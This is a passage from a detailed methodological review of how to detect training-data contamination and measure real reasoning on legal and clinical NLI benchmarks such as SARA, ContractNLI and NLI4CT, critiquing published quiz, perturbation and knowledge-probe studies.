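The best evidence that models can pick out original text they have not seen comes from books. Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, showed OpenAI models a paragraph from a technical book alongside three machine-written paraphrases and asked which was the original. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. On books published after the models' training data ended, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose correctly 31% of the time, GPT-4o mini 57% and GPT-4o 78%.

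The kappa correction doesn't remove this effect, because p_e comes from questions in which all four texts are rewordings, with no natural-sounding original to spot. A better correction would replace p_e with u, the share of originals the model finds among items it has never seen. For Gemini 3 Pro, the estimate would be (0.92 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or 64%, if u were 0.78, and 20% if u were 0.90.

Kordjamshidi and colleagues tried to prevent such clues by telling Claude to avoid rare or informal words and use only synonyms that would look natural in a statute. But one option in their sample question, "No additional taxpayer is entitled to a deduction regarding Alice", is stiffer than what most people would write.

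The way the options overlap can also give away the original. In Golchin and Surdeanu's example, about the hotel chain Premier Inn, the original wording is "has announced it is investing £35m". One rewording keeps "announced" but has "spending", another keeps "investing" but has "declared", and the third changes both words. Only the original contains both of the words that appear twice, so a careful reader could pick it out without having seen it. Claude's instructions for SARA are to vary which words it changes, which makes this pattern more likely. The clue won't always work. In the SARA sample, the most common wording would point away from the original, because three of the four options have "No additional taxpayer", which the instructions list as a substitute for "No other taxpayer".

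Several results suggest that style alone doesn't explain the quiz scores:

- Golchin and Surdeanu also tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on items they hadn't trained on, and the models found at most 5% of the originals. Both are old models, though, and Llama 2 hardly ever chose the positions where the originals were, so the low scores may partly reflect position bias.
- GPT-4o found 78% of the originals in unseen books but at most 29% in SARA. SARA's rewordings must therefore be harder to tell apart by style, or the "none" option, which the book test lacked, gave GPT-4o a way to avoid guessing.
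- On RTE, a general NLI set, GPT-3.5 found 71% of the originals and the stronger GPT-4 found 60%.

Comparing two reasoning settings of GPT-5.2 could have helped, since reasoning longer doesn't change what a model saw in training. GPT-5.2 identified 67% of the original SARA questions at low effort and 73% at medium effort. The extra reasoning may have helped it compare the options, but a difference of six questions in about 100 could also be chance.

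Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have had an advantage because it wrote the rewordings. In *DE-COP*, which introduced the book test, Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that Claude 2.1's detection score fell from 0.948 to 0.884 (0.5 is chance) when ChatGPT wrote the rewordings instead of an earlier Claude. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) used an older Claude model for its rewordings to reduce this problem. Golchin and Surdeanu had GPT-4 write the rewordings for a quiz it then took, so their estimates for GPT-4 may be too high.

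The high estimates for the newest models could therefore reflect memorisation, skill at spotting the original, or both. GPT-4o's low estimate is easier to interpret because, even if memorisation accounts for all of it, the model recognised less than a third of the items. Its training data may have included others that it did not retain, so the estimate isn't an upper limit on how many items the data included.

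### A control with unpublished cases

Giving the same models the same quiz on unpublished items would largely settle the question. Someone would write about 100 new tax cases in SARA's style and keep them offline. Claude would reword them under the same instructions, and each model would take both quizzes. If Gemini 3 Pro found 92% of the published originals and about 90% of the unpublished ones, there would be almost no evidence that it remembered SARA. If it found only 20% of the unpublished ones, that would be strong evidence that it had seen SARA.

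With 100 cases in each quiz, a difference between 92% and 80% would be reliable, but one between 92% and 85% would not. The test also loses power as models improve. Rosenblat and colleagues estimate that a difference between seen and unseen paragraphs could become undetectable once a model finds more than 96% of unseen originals.

Their own study used this kind of control. GPT-4o did well on unseen books, but it did better on many of the older ones. For text behind a paywall, an older book had an 82% chance of scoring higher than a newer one, where 50% would mean no difference. The 95% confidence interval was wide (60% to 96%) because the comparison included only five newer books. For GPT-4o mini, which had much the same training cutoff, the chance was 56%. A control can therefore still reveal evidence of memory when the model is also good at spotting style.

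The new cases would need new wording as well as a new date. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) found that some fact-checking items published after a model's training still looked contaminated because they relied on older facts. A new tax case that reused SARA's sentence about no other taxpayer being entitled to a deduction would cause a similar problem, since a model might recognise the sentence. A useful check on the paraphrases is to give the quiz to people, as Duarte and colleagues did. Their ten volunteers picked the original book passage 34% of the time, not much better than guessing, and did slightly better on the newer books.

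Researchers could also check the quiz on an open model by searching its training data for SARA and comparing what they find with the quiz result. In earlier comparisons, the two methods haven't agreed well. OpenAI's search for matching strings flagged about 25% of HumanEval, a programming test, in GPT-4's training data, while Golchin and Surdeanu's quiz estimated 56% to 57%. Golchin and Surdeanu conclude that the quiz finds more contamination, and OpenAI's search was crude, but a quiz that rewards good guesses would also give a higher figure.

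### Comparing scores with a reference test

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) defines contamination as a score that is higher than the model's results on similar tests would predict. The method doesn't test whether a model has seen the items, and the definition includes inflation from other causes, such as a developer choosing the version of a model that happens to do best on a popular test.

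ConStat needs a reference test and a group of comparison models. All the models take both tests, and a curve fitted to the comparison models' scores is used to predict a model's score on the original test from its score on the reference test. In the paper's example, the suspect model scores 60% on the reference test. Comparison models at that level score about 37% on the original test, but the suspect model scores 72%, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. To check whether chance could explain the gap, the method repeats the calculation many times with random selections of models and items.

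The meaning of the result depends on which test is used for comparison. If a model does badly on reworded versions of the test items, it has memorised their wording. If it does well on those but badly on new items of the same type, it has memorised the particular problems. If it does badly only on a different test of the same skill, the cause could be contamination or just a difference between the tests.

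Dekoninck and colleagues tested ConStat on 61 models that they had trained on test items or paraphrases of them. It detected 89% of the models that had learned the exact wording and 98% of those that had learned the particular problems. The best rival methods detected 85% and 71%, even with thresholds tuned on items known to be clean, which testers rarely have in practice.

ConStat would be harder to use on SARA because every recent model could have seen the dataset. If the comparison models had all gained about as much from the leak as the suspect model, the gain would appear in the fitted curve as a difference in difficulty. Dekoninck and colleagues accept this risk because contaminated comparison models make the method miss leaks rather than report false ones. They also suggest removing suspicious models from the comparison group.

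ConStat can also miss a leak that improves performance on a whole type of problem. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on half of the MuSR story problems, its score on the other half rose by about 20 points too. A reference test made of new MuSR problems would therefore show no unusual gap. By Dekoninck and colleagues' definition, finding no contamination would be correct unless the gain disappears on a different test of the same skill.

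### Models trained to reason

Most of the leading models on SARA are reasoning models, and contamination is much harder to detect in them. In October 2025, Wang and colleagues tested ten detection methods on models they had trained on half the questions from each of six mathematics and science tests. They measured how often each method rated a question from that half as more likely to have been seen than one from the other half. Guessing would score 50%.

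Some detection methods worked well after the model was fine-tuned on the leaked questions. The best one, which compares the model's probabilities with those of a reference model, averaged 89%. Several simpler probability tests averaged about 73%. Wang and colleagues then briefly trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to practice problems. The methods that had worked became less accurate, and further training reduced their accuracy more. The longest run had 156 steps, far fewer than some developers use.

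The model retained what it had learned from the leaked questions, since most of the gain in its scores remained. Reinforcement learning had made it assign higher probabilities to its answers in general, so the probabilities for leaked and clean questions became more alike. Wang and colleagues trace this to a part of the training formula that limits how far each update can move the model. A simpler method without that part left the leaked questions detectable, and adding the part made them harder to detect. Many reinforcement learning methods use a similar formula, so a developer could hide a leak unintentionally.

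They also leaked questions to models that could already reason, as the last step of training. Scores rose sharply in some cases, yet almost every detection method did little better than guessing from the start. The models had become more confident on both the leaked questions and similar ones they hadn't seen. Testers are also at a disadvantage because they have only the questions and answers, while the model trained on pages of worked reasoning that the developer keeps private. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) proposes a test called Zero-CoT Truncation to find contamination that evades existing methods (CoT, or chain of thought, is the model's written reasoning).

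The experiments used small models and no NLI items, and the multiple-choice quiz wasn't among the ten methods. They still mean that a negative result from a probability test is weak evidence that a reasoning model hasn't seen the test items. On SARA, testers could therefore get a false positive from the quiz and a false negative from the same model's token probabilities.

### Checks on ContractNLI, NLI4CT and MedNLI

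Most published checks cover widely used general tests. The *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024), a register that researchers compiled for a workshop, has 566 entries on 91 datasets. Golchin and Surdeanu tested the NLI sets RTE and WNLI, and Madaan and colleagues searched for five general NLI sets. No one seems to have published a similar check of ContractNLI.

ContractNLI would be difficult to check with the methods used on SARA. Its contracts and hypotheses are public, so if a model recognised either, that would show only that it had seen the source text or the task. Testers could instead find test contracts where the official label is clearly wrong and count how often a model gives the same wrong answer. If it does so more often than its errors on new contracts would predict, it has probably seen the answers.

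NLI4CT is better suited to a quiz because experts wrote its statements for the dataset, and those statements are unlikely to appear elsewhere unless someone copied them. The 2024 edition's paraphrases could also serve as a reference test for ConStat, unless the model was trained on that edition.

In MedNLI, even the premises come from restricted hospital notes, so if a model could recite a long one exactly, that would be strong evidence of a leak. A leak is possible despite the restrictions. Golchin and Surdeanu point out that a popular dataset-sharing website hosted copies of OntoNotes and CoNLL-2003, although their licences prohibit it.

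## Testing models on altered and newly written items

A model that has only memorised SARA's answers should do badly when the questions change. An evaluator can raise the incomes in a tax case, work out the new tax and test the model again. Solving the new case takes the same skill, but the old answer no longer helps. The evaluator doesn't have to find out what the model saw in training, which is the hardest part of detecting contamination.

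If a model scores about as well on altered or newly written items as on the original ones, leaked answers can't have contributed much to its original score. A lower score is harder to interpret, because the new items may be more difficult or have wrong labels.

### What a drop in score can mean

In the earlier formula, a leak adds c(m − a) to a model's score, where c is the share of items seen, m the accuracy on those and a the accuracy without the leak. If the model's memory is no help on the altered items and its accuracy there is a′, then

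drop = c(m − a) + (a − a′)

The drop in a model's score from the original test to an altered one combines what a leak added to the original score with the effect of any change in difficulty. For example, if a leak has raised a model's score from 90% to 95% and the model then scores 80% on the altered test, the leak accounts for five points of the 15-point drop and the change in difficulty accounts for the other ten.

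The size of a drop can't separate the two terms. The pattern of errors, and of which models fall, is more informative:

| Cause of the drop | Which models fall | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered answers | Those that have seen the test | The old answer, on items where the correct answer has changed |
| Shallow skill | Those that rely on the usual answer, whether or not they have seen the test | The usual answer, on items where it is wrong |
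| Harder items | Most models, and probably people too | Mistakes on the steps that the change added |
| Wrong labels | Strong models in particular | Answers that agree with other strong models but not with the answer key |

The most direct test for memorization is to alter a question and count how often a model still gives the original answer. *LASTINGBENCH* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to questions about long documents, a different task from NLI, reversing the meaning of each question so that the original answer no longer fitted. On HotpotQA, whose questions draw on several documents, Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer 40% of the time and GPT-4o 18%.

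Rewording questions without changing their meaning gave much less consistent results. When Fang and colleagues paraphrased the questions in another of their sets, 2WikiMQA, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 83% to 50%, while Phi-4's rose from 63% to 80%. Removing leaked answers can't raise a score by 17 points, so new wording must affect scores in other ways.

### Changed incomes and tax rules in SARA

The most thorough test of this kind on the three specialist sets is SARA+, which Kordjamshidi and colleagues built from SARA in 2026. They had GPT-5.2 change numbers in the statutes and cases, each time in both the English text and the Prolog code. The Prolog program then computed the new answers. People checked all the new rules and some of the new cases.

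| Version | Statute | Case | Statement to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed rules | New figures | Original | Original, with the label worked out again |
| Changed case | Original | Amounts moved by up to 30% | New; false ones are about 1–5% away from the correct tax |
| Both changed | New figures | Amounts moved by up to 30% | New; false ones are about 1–5% away from the correct tax |
| Paraphrase | Original | Reworded, same facts | Original |

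The number changes apply to the 100 yes-or-no cases that need arithmetic and to the questions about tax owed. The paraphrases apply to the 172 yes-or-no cases that need only legal concepts.

For example, Alice and Bob, the married couple from the GPT-4 launch, have a taxable income of $54,981 and owe $10,598 under SARA's rates. If both their incomes rose by 10%, they would owe $12,809. A false statement that overstated this tax by 2% would give it as $13,065. If their incomes stayed the same but the 28% rate became 30%, they would owe $10,959, and a statement that they owe $10,598 would change from true to false.

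These are the scores when the models read the statute and answer directly:

| Model | Yes or no: original | Changed case | Changed rules | Both changed | Tax owed: original | Tax owed: both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 85% | 85% | 73% | 80% | 74% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97% | 85% | 84% | 73% | 82% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 86% | 84% | 75% | 81% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 84% | 85% | 82% | 70% | 54% |
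| Claude Opus 4 | 95% | 83% | 84% | 85% | 49% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 82% | 81% | 84% | 42% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 80% | 81% | 80% | 10% | 15% |

GPT-5 loses 13 points on the yes-or-no cases after either change and 25 after both, while GPT-4o stays at about 80% throughout. Kordjamshidi and colleagues interpret this as evidence of contamination, because GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 also had the lowest estimates in their multiple-choice quiz.

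### Other explanations for the fall

The new false statements may be harder to reject. The method SARA's creators used to pair the original cases did not require a false statement to be close to the truth. In the exemption case that Kordjamshidi and colleagues reprint, the false amount is $0, which a reader can reject without any arithmetic. A model has to get the calculation almost exactly right to reject $13,065 when the correct tax is $12,809.

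But this explanation doesn't fit all the results. Scores fell just as much in the changed-rules version, which keeps the original statements. Some of those statements may have become near misses by accident, like the $10,598 in the example, but nobody deliberately set them 1–5% from the correct amount. Near misses should also have lowered GPT-4o's score the most, because it is so poor at exact calculation, but its score didn't fall.

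Nine of the twelve models scored at least 95% on the original numerical cases. These nine scored between 83% and 86% on the changed cases, and between 83% and 85% under the changed rules. If their mistakes on 100 cases were independent, their scores would typically differ from the average by three or four points. They differ by about one, so the models are probably missing many of the same cases, which suggests a problem with those particular items.

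Shared memory of the old labels could also cause this, at least under the changed rules. If so, scores should drop more for models trained on more of SARA, but the seven of these models with quiz estimates show no such trend on the changed cases (a correlation of −0.21). A better check would be whether the missed cases are the ones whose labels changed, but the published scores don't report those cases separately.

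The tax-amount questions are stronger evidence against a large effect from memory. Remembering the original dollar amount doesn't help once the incomes and rates have changed, and a model has almost no chance of guessing the new one. GPT-5 got 74% exactly right with both changed, compared with 80% on the original questions. GPT-5.1 fell further, from 82% to 66%, a drop that chance doesn't readily explain with about 96 questions. Leaked answers may have helped GPT-5.1 on the original questions, but it could do most of the calculations without them.

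With both changes, the average score across all twelve models fell by 15 points on the yes-or-no cases and by 9 on the amounts. If leaked answers had inflated the scores, the amount scores should have fallen more, because they had more room for improvement. Kordjamshidi and colleagues say the contrast between direct answering and Prolog is even stronger for the amounts, but their scores don't support this.

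GPT-5's score of 73% with both changes is especially odd. If it can calculate the exact tax in 74% of cases and guesses the rest, it should judge about 87% of the statements correctly, or more if the yes-or-no cases need fewer steps. GPT-4.1 calculated only 32% of the amounts correctly, yet it scored 84% on the statements.

One possible explanation is that the answer key disagrees with the English text in some cases. A model that applied the text correctly would then lose points, while a model that guessed would still be right half the time. SARA's Prolog program reproduces every original answer, but it may give wrong answers for incomes and rates it was never written to handle. Until someone works through the disputed cases by hand, the drop on yes-or-no cases is weak evidence of contamination, while the scores on tax owed are good evidence of real skill.

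### Paraphrased cases and translation to Prolog

Paraphrasing the 172 conceptual cases had almost no effect on scores overall. The average for direct answering fell from 88.8% to 88.2%, although GPT-5.2's score rose from 86% to 92%. The models therefore don't depend on SARA's exact wording. They could still remember the cases in a more general way, since training on reworded items raised scores in the MuSR experiment described earlier.

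SARA+ does not provide a harder test of the conceptual cases, which make up 63% of the yes-or-no cases, and none of their labels changed. Changing a brother to a son, for example, would often reverse the answer and show whether a model took the family relationships into account.

When the models translated the cases into Prolog, their average scores barely moved:

| Questions and method | Original | Changed case | Changed rules | Both changed |
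|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no with arithmetic, direct answering | 93.2% | 83.3% | 83.4% | 78.1% |
| Yes or no with arithmetic, translation to Prolog | 94.1% | 94.6% | 93.5% | 92.2% |
| Tax owed, direct answering | 58.3% | 52.9% | 56.1% | 49.6% |
| Tax owed, translation to Prolog | 82.9% | 79.2% | 79.5% | 79.8% |

(These are simple averages of the published scores for the twelve models.)

Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that the Prolog method generalises better. This is an advantage for someone who needs correct tax calculations, since a program applies a new rate as reliably as an old one. It is weaker evidence that the models themselves generalise. When only the rules change, the model translates the same case as before and the program applies the new rules, so the score should stay about the same even if the model cannot apply an unfamiliar rule.

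The Prolog method also has a scoring advantage, because it computes answers with the same rules that produced the answer key. If a rule in the code differs from the English statute, a model that answers from the statute is marked wrong where a model that translates the case into Prolog would be marked right. Such errors could partly explain the large gap between the two methods on the altered yes-or-no cases.

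Some scores changed much more than the averages. With Prolog, o4-mini fell from 85% to 69% on tax owed when only the rules changed, and o1 fell from 79% to 66%. Harder translation can't explain these drops, because the cases were the same. The models may have translated some cases differently on the second run, or old translation mistakes may have mattered more under the new rules. GPT-4o's score on the yes-or-no cases fell from 92% to 80% when both the rules and the cases changed.

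### Invented statutes

Another way to remove the effect of memory is to test models on invented rules. In 2023, Blair-Stanek and colleagues wanted to know how much GPT-3's patchy knowledge of tax law was affecting its answers on SARA, so they wrote a program that generates short statutes full of nonsense words, numbered like sections of the US Code.

In one example, section 1001(a) defines a "rolang" as any "soultratessly" or "parkinse". Subsection (b) defines a soultratessly, and subsection (c) defines a parkinse as any "portle" or "frestes". Given that Alexis is a portle, GPT-3 had to decide whether section 1001(b) applies to her. It doesn't, because portles come under subsection (c). GPT-3 restated all three definitions more or less correctly but then answered that section 1001(b) applied.

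The researchers could make the statutes harder by adding alternatives to each definition (width) or more layers of definitions (depth). On the simplest statutes, with a width and depth of two, GPT-3 was right 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With four alternatives in each definition, it scored 69%. Almost all its errors (97% in one set of runs) came from answering that a provision applied when it didn't.

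Blair-Stanek and colleagues also rewrote each statute as ordinary numbered sentences with the same definitions. GPT-3 got 6,562 of 9,000 questions right in this form and 6,537 in the statutory form, so the statutory form didn't explain its errors.

GPT-3's errors came partly from how the question was worded. When the prompt included two solved examples, GPT-3 got all 1,000 questions on the simplest statutes right, so it could evidently follow two definitions in a row once it had seen what "applicable" meant. Its accuracy also ranged from 52% to 77% across seven phrasings of the question. On statutes with a width and depth of three, two examples raised its score only from 75% to 81%, which suggests a real difficulty with longer chains of definitions.

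The invented statutes control for memory better than SARA+ does, because a model can't benefit from remembering the answers or knowing real law. They don't show how much memory raised GPT-3's SARA score, though, because they are far simpler than the tax code and contain no exceptions, dates or arithmetic. The code is public, so researchers could generate new statutes to test current models and add those features.

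### Hypotheses rewritten with "not", "if" and "unless"

The paper behind the near-perfect claim instead made the hypotheses more complicated. Nananukul and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite hypotheses from ContractNLI, SARA and BioMedNLI using eleven prompt templates. Each template added a negation, a condition ("if") or an exception ("unless") and specified the label the new hypothesis had to have.

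One rewritten SARA hypothesis reads, in essence, that if Alice is a head of household with a taxable income of $194,512, she does not have to pay $57,509 in tax. A model now has to both check the calculation and track the negation.

The best scores on the rewritten sets were much lower than those reported for the originals:

| Set | Rewritten hypotheses | Of which "unless" | Best score with ordinary prompting | Best score with any method |
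|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContractNLI | 1,000 | 314 | 70.1% | 70.2% |
| SARA | 261 | 89 | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| BioMedNLI | 200 | 49 | 76.0% | 78.0% |

The last column includes LOGicalThought, the paper's own method, which gives the model a logic program and a map of the relevant rules along with the question. It raised weaker models' scores considerably but added at most two points to the best result on each set.

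Flaws in the automatic rewriting are a plausible part of the explanation for these low scores, though the scores could also mean that models can't handle exceptions and negations. Nananukul and colleagues also wrote 149 items by hand, based on the rules of the game Dungeons & Dragons, with a similar mix of negations, conditions and exceptions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 92.4% on these with basic prompting, but only 65.5% on the rewritten SARA items. The best score on the handwritten items with any method was 95.3%. The game's rules may be easier than tax law, but that can't explain the gap by itself, because DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.79% on the original SARA cases.

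The team checked the rewritten items in three ways. A keyword filter confirmed that each hypothesis contained the intended kind of wording, but it didn't test whether the label was correct. Two older NLI classifiers then scored 16 to 19 points lower on the new hypotheses than on the originals. The team took this as proof that the new items were harder, but wrong labels would also lower the scores. Finally, people reviewed a sample of 100 items from each set and judged the labels correct. The paper doesn't report how many reviewers there were, how often they disagreed, or whether they chose a label before seeing the official one.

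Another result casts doubt on the labels. Nananukul and colleagues used a language model to judge the written reasoning in cases where LOGicalThought and step-by-step prompting gave different answers. In 41% of these cases, the judge approved the step-by-step reasoning even though the final answer was marked wrong. The judge may have been too lenient, and these were all cases on which the two methods disagreed. But errors in the answer key would also lead to good reasoning being paired with answers marked wrong.

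### Whether "unless" statements have clear labels

The "unless" items are the most doubtful because one of the templates seems to get the logic wrong. "A unless B" normally means that A is true if B is false. If B is true, A can be either true or false, so the statement is false only when A and B are both false.

The template for contradictions prompts GPT-4o to write a statement whose exception is true according to the evidence, and to treat that statement as a contradiction.

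One of the paper's BioMedNLI examples names skin infection as the trial's most common adverse event "unless anemia occurred more frequently". If the trial report lists more cases of anaemia than of skin infection, most readers would say that the statement is correct, since it allows for this situation, but the template would label it a contradiction. A reader could defend that label by arguing that the main claim, about skin infection, is false. Entailment is still the better-supported answer, and a model that chose it would be marked wrong.

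Another template makes the exception false. Its labels are easier to defend, but the statements can still be strange. In one SARA case, a couple with a taxable income of $17,330 owes $2,600, and the rewritten statement adds "unless taxable income was $20,000". The model ended its reasoning by calling the statement "fundamentally sound but misleading", which isn't an available label.

The paper doesn't report how many items came from each template. If half of SARA's 89 "unless" items had the wrong label, a perfect reader would score about 83% on the full set. That would explain a large part of the fall from above 90% to 74%, but not all of it. Separate scores for each template would help, because a strong model should do unusually badly on the template with the faulty logic.

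### Searching for contracts that models get wrong

In September 2026, Kumaran and colleagues searched for the changes that cause the most errors. Their method, HARDEN, edits the contract but keeps the hypothesis and label the same. Claude Opus 4.8 writes 11 variants of a contract, each using a particular kind of complication, such as extra legal boilerplate. Other calls to Claude reject variants that look unrealistic or lose the information needed for the answer. The model under test then answers each remaining variant ten times. The search keeps the lowest-scoring variants, builds on the hardest one and repeats the process for four rounds. It drops any variant that the model never gets right.

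On 200 ContractNLI pairs, the scores of the three Qwen3.5 models fell from 70.5–72.9% to 53.8–60.0%. The paper gives the average reduction as 15.6%, meaning percentage points.

One example is the agreement between CombiChem and DuPont Pharmaceuticals, which has no clause on returning or destroying information. The search added a formal preamble about the companies' wish to exchange information and put addresses for notices at the end, but left the relevant clauses unchanged. The largest Qwen3.5 model went from ten correct answers out of ten to three. This is a serious weakness in a program meant to review contracts, because they are full of such padding.

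The average reduction is harder to interpret, because a search for low scores also picks variants that scored low by chance. Suppose a model answers a case correctly 70% of the time, and Claude writes 20 variants that don't affect its accuracy. If the model answers each variant ten times, there is a 62% chance that it gets four or fewer right on at least one. If the published scores use the same answers that the search used to choose the variants, some of the 15.6 points are luck. Scoring the chosen variants again on new answers would show how much.

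In the same paper, Kumaran and colleagues also had Claude rewrite each contract once to make it harder, without seeing how the tested model did. After the same checks, ContractNLI scores fell by only 0.3 points on average. These single rewrites are the better test of whether models rely on memorised wording, and they gave no sign that the models did. HARDEN's much larger drop depends on its search, and it measures how badly a model does on contracts selected to make that model fail.

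Searching for failures also tends to collect items with wrong labels. If an edit accidentally changes the correct answer, a good model will seem to fail, and the search will keep that edit. The method therefore depends heavily on its correctness check, and the human evidence for that check is weak. In a study of 40 altered items, most participants accepted 39 as still correct, including 19 of the 20 that the check had rejected. The authors then labelled 21 items themselves, and the check agreed with them on 18. The check accepted two of the 17 items they considered wrong.

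Those studies used financial questions and biomedical abstracts. None of the human correctness checks covered ContractNLI, where adding one sentence can change the correct label from "not mentioned" to "entailment".

### Controls for an altered test set

A program should compute the new answers wherever the rules are precise enough, as in SARA+ and the invented statutes. This avoids the main weakness of the "unless" items, whose labels came from instructions to a language model. The program also needs an independent check. For SARA+, a second programmer could code the changed statutes from the English text alone, and reviewers could examine every case where the two programs disagree.

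Altered items should be as difficult as the originals apart from the change under study. In SARA+, the incomes and the false statements changed together. An evaluator could separate the two effects by keeping the original cases and replacing only the false amounts with ones that differ from the correct tax by 1–5%. If GPT-5 fell from 98% to 85% on those items, the new false amounts would explain the drop, because the incomes would be unchanged.

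People should label a sample of the new items without seeing the answer key. If they find no errors in a random sample of 60, the error rate in the whole set is probably below 5%. They should also review every item that several strong models get "wrong" in the same way, since the key is most likely to be mistaken on those items. Human review is the only reliable check on the labels for edited contracts, because no program can compute the answers.

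The most useful control is a model of similar ability that has never seen the original items. If an exposed model loses 13 points on the new items and an unexposed one loses 9, memorization accounts for about 4 of the 13 points, provided the new items are equally hard for both models. GPT-4o is a poor control for GPT-5 because it was much weaker and probably got some of the difficult cases right by guessing. Researchers could use an open model whose training data they have searched for SARA without finding it, or train two copies of one model, including SARA in the training data of only one.

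Even with a good control, 100 altered cases are too few to compare two models' drops in accuracy reliably. At the accuracies in SARA+, the drops would have to differ by about 11 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. With thousands of altered cases, which a program can easily generate, a difference of about five points would be enough, and the main source of uncertainty would be the 100 original numerical cases.

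Clinical researchers can generate items from templates in a similar way, but contract tests need new documents. Many of ContractNLI's agreements came from US securities filings, and companies continue to file new ones. An evaluator could collect agreements filed after a model's training cutoff, have lawyers label them for the same 17 hypotheses, and compare the model's scores on the new and original agreements.

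## Separating clinical knowledge from clinical inference

A model can get a clinical item right without using the premise. If the statement is that metformin will improve a diabetic patient's blood sugar, a model that has learned what the drug does may label it as entailed regardless of the patient's notes. A model can also have learned that metformin is dangerous in severe kidney disease, be given notes that record this condition, and still label the statement as entailed. Clinical premises leave most of the medicine unstated, so accuracy on NLI4CT or MedNLI combines a model's medical knowledge with its ability to apply that knowledge.

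### A benchmark with paired knowledge probes

In *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (August 2025), Jullien, Valentino and Freitas tried to measure clinical knowledge and clinical inference separately. They wrote 40 short clinical items, ten for each of four families of reasoning, with the three usual NLI labels. Each item has two probes, one true statement and one false statement about the medical fact or research principle behind it, and the model has to say which is which. If a model passes the probes but fails the item, the failure is unlikely to come from missing knowledge.

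The study tested OpenAI's o3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 3B, collecting ten answers per item, with and without an instruction to reason step by step.

| Family | Typical item | Accuracy on items | Accuracy on probes | Agreement between repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal attribution | Wounds heal after a treatment, with no comparison group | 46% | 93% | 84% |
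| Compositional grounding | A drug, dose and patient that are unsafe in combination | 5% | 96% | 87% |
| Epistemic verification | A doctor's diagnosis conflicts with the test results | 24% | 93% | 90% |
| Risk state abstraction | A common minor side effect and a rare grave one | 9% | 86% | 85% |

(The accuracies are simple averages of the published scores.)

Jullien and colleagues report overall means of 91.8% on the probes and 25% on the items, with 4% on compositional grounding. Their detailed scores average 21% on the items, but the difference is too small to affect the argument. The last column gives the share of a model's ten answers that match its most common one. This share averages 87%, compared with about 49% for random guessing among three labels, so the models were repeating the same mistakes. They conclude that current models hold the medical facts but lack the internal structure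 to combine them, and that scaling alone won't fix this.

The scores are suspiciously low for that conclusion. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Weak reasoning alone should leave a model near that level, but most of these scores are well below it. Every causal and compositional item has the label "contradiction", so a system that always gave that answer would score at least 50%.

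### The metformin case

One compositional item describes a 68-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease who takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day. Her eGFR, a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood, is 25. The statement is that the treatment should improve her blood sugar, reduce her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys in the long term. To reach the official label, contradiction, a model has to:

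1. recognise that an eGFR below 30 means severe kidney impairment;
2. recall that metformin is contraindicated at that level, because it can cause lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood;
3. conclude that a clinician shouldn't expect the listed benefits.

The true probe states the first two steps, so the model only has to agree. The false probe states that the dose is acceptable and doesn't raise the risk. A model that answers both correctly can recognise the fact when it is stated, but might not recall it unprompted. The gap between probes and items can therefore come from failing to recall the fact as well as from failing to reason with it.

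One published answer to this item is contradiction, based on the contraindication. Another is neutral, because metformin is described as a common treatment for blood sugar that isn't known for protecting the kidneys. The second answer contains a serious clinical error, whichever label is correct, because it leaves out the danger to the patient.

The label is open to dispute. Jullien and colleagues define a contradiction as a pair that can't both be true in any possible situation. But a contraindication means only that a drug's danger outweighs its benefit, so metformin might still lower this woman's blood sugar. "Contradiction" therefore doesn't follow from the definition, though it is a reasonable clinical judgement, because the claim about kidney protection is weaker and one false part makes the whole statement false.

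The paper also considers only situations that are clinically plausible and comply with protocol. If a premise describes a contraindicated prescription that breaks protocol, none of these situations makes it true. Under the paper's formulas, every statement is then both entailed and contradicted.

Another compositional item has a label that is much harder to dispute. An elderly leukaemia patient receives 120 mg of fludarabine per square metre of body surface daily for 14 days, and the statement to be judged is that this will lead to remission and longer survival. The standard course is 25 mg per square metre daily for five days, so the patient would get 13 times the usual total. A model that accepts the statement because fludarabine treats this leukaemia has failed to take the dose into account.

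### How much the labels explain

The causal items have the clearest labelling problem. In one, 8 of 20 wounds healed within 14 days of treatment with silver sulfadiazine, and the statement to be judged is that the drug accelerates healing. Without a comparison group, the result neither establishes the claim nor rules it out. The item is therefore neutral by the paper's definition, but the template labels all such items as contradictions. Jullien and colleagues describe a model's answer of "neutral" to this item as correct, so it is unclear which answer they scored as correct.

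They don't publish how often the models answered "neutral", but the scores put limits on how much this could matter. Suppose the scoring followed the templates:

| Change to the answer key | Highest possible average |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| "Neutral" replaces "contradiction" on causal items | 23% |
| Either answer counts on causal items | 35% |
| Either answer counts on causal and compositional items | 58% |

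The second row barely differs from the first because the answers that now earn points would lose them. The last two rows assume that every wrong answer was "neutral", but some weren't. One model accepted the claim about silver sulfadiazine because 40% of the wounds had healed. The causal labels can therefore explain at most 14 points of the roughly 70-point gap. The compositional labels could explain up to 24 more, but cases like fludarabine make the true figure lower.

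Some risk items depend on a definition of risk that they don't state. In one trial, 20 of 70 patients had injection site pain and three had heart attacks. The official label for the statement that the pain carried the highest risk is contradiction, because the paper defines risk as probability multiplied by harm. In epidemiology, though, the risk of an event is often the proportion of people who have it, and by that measure the statement is true.

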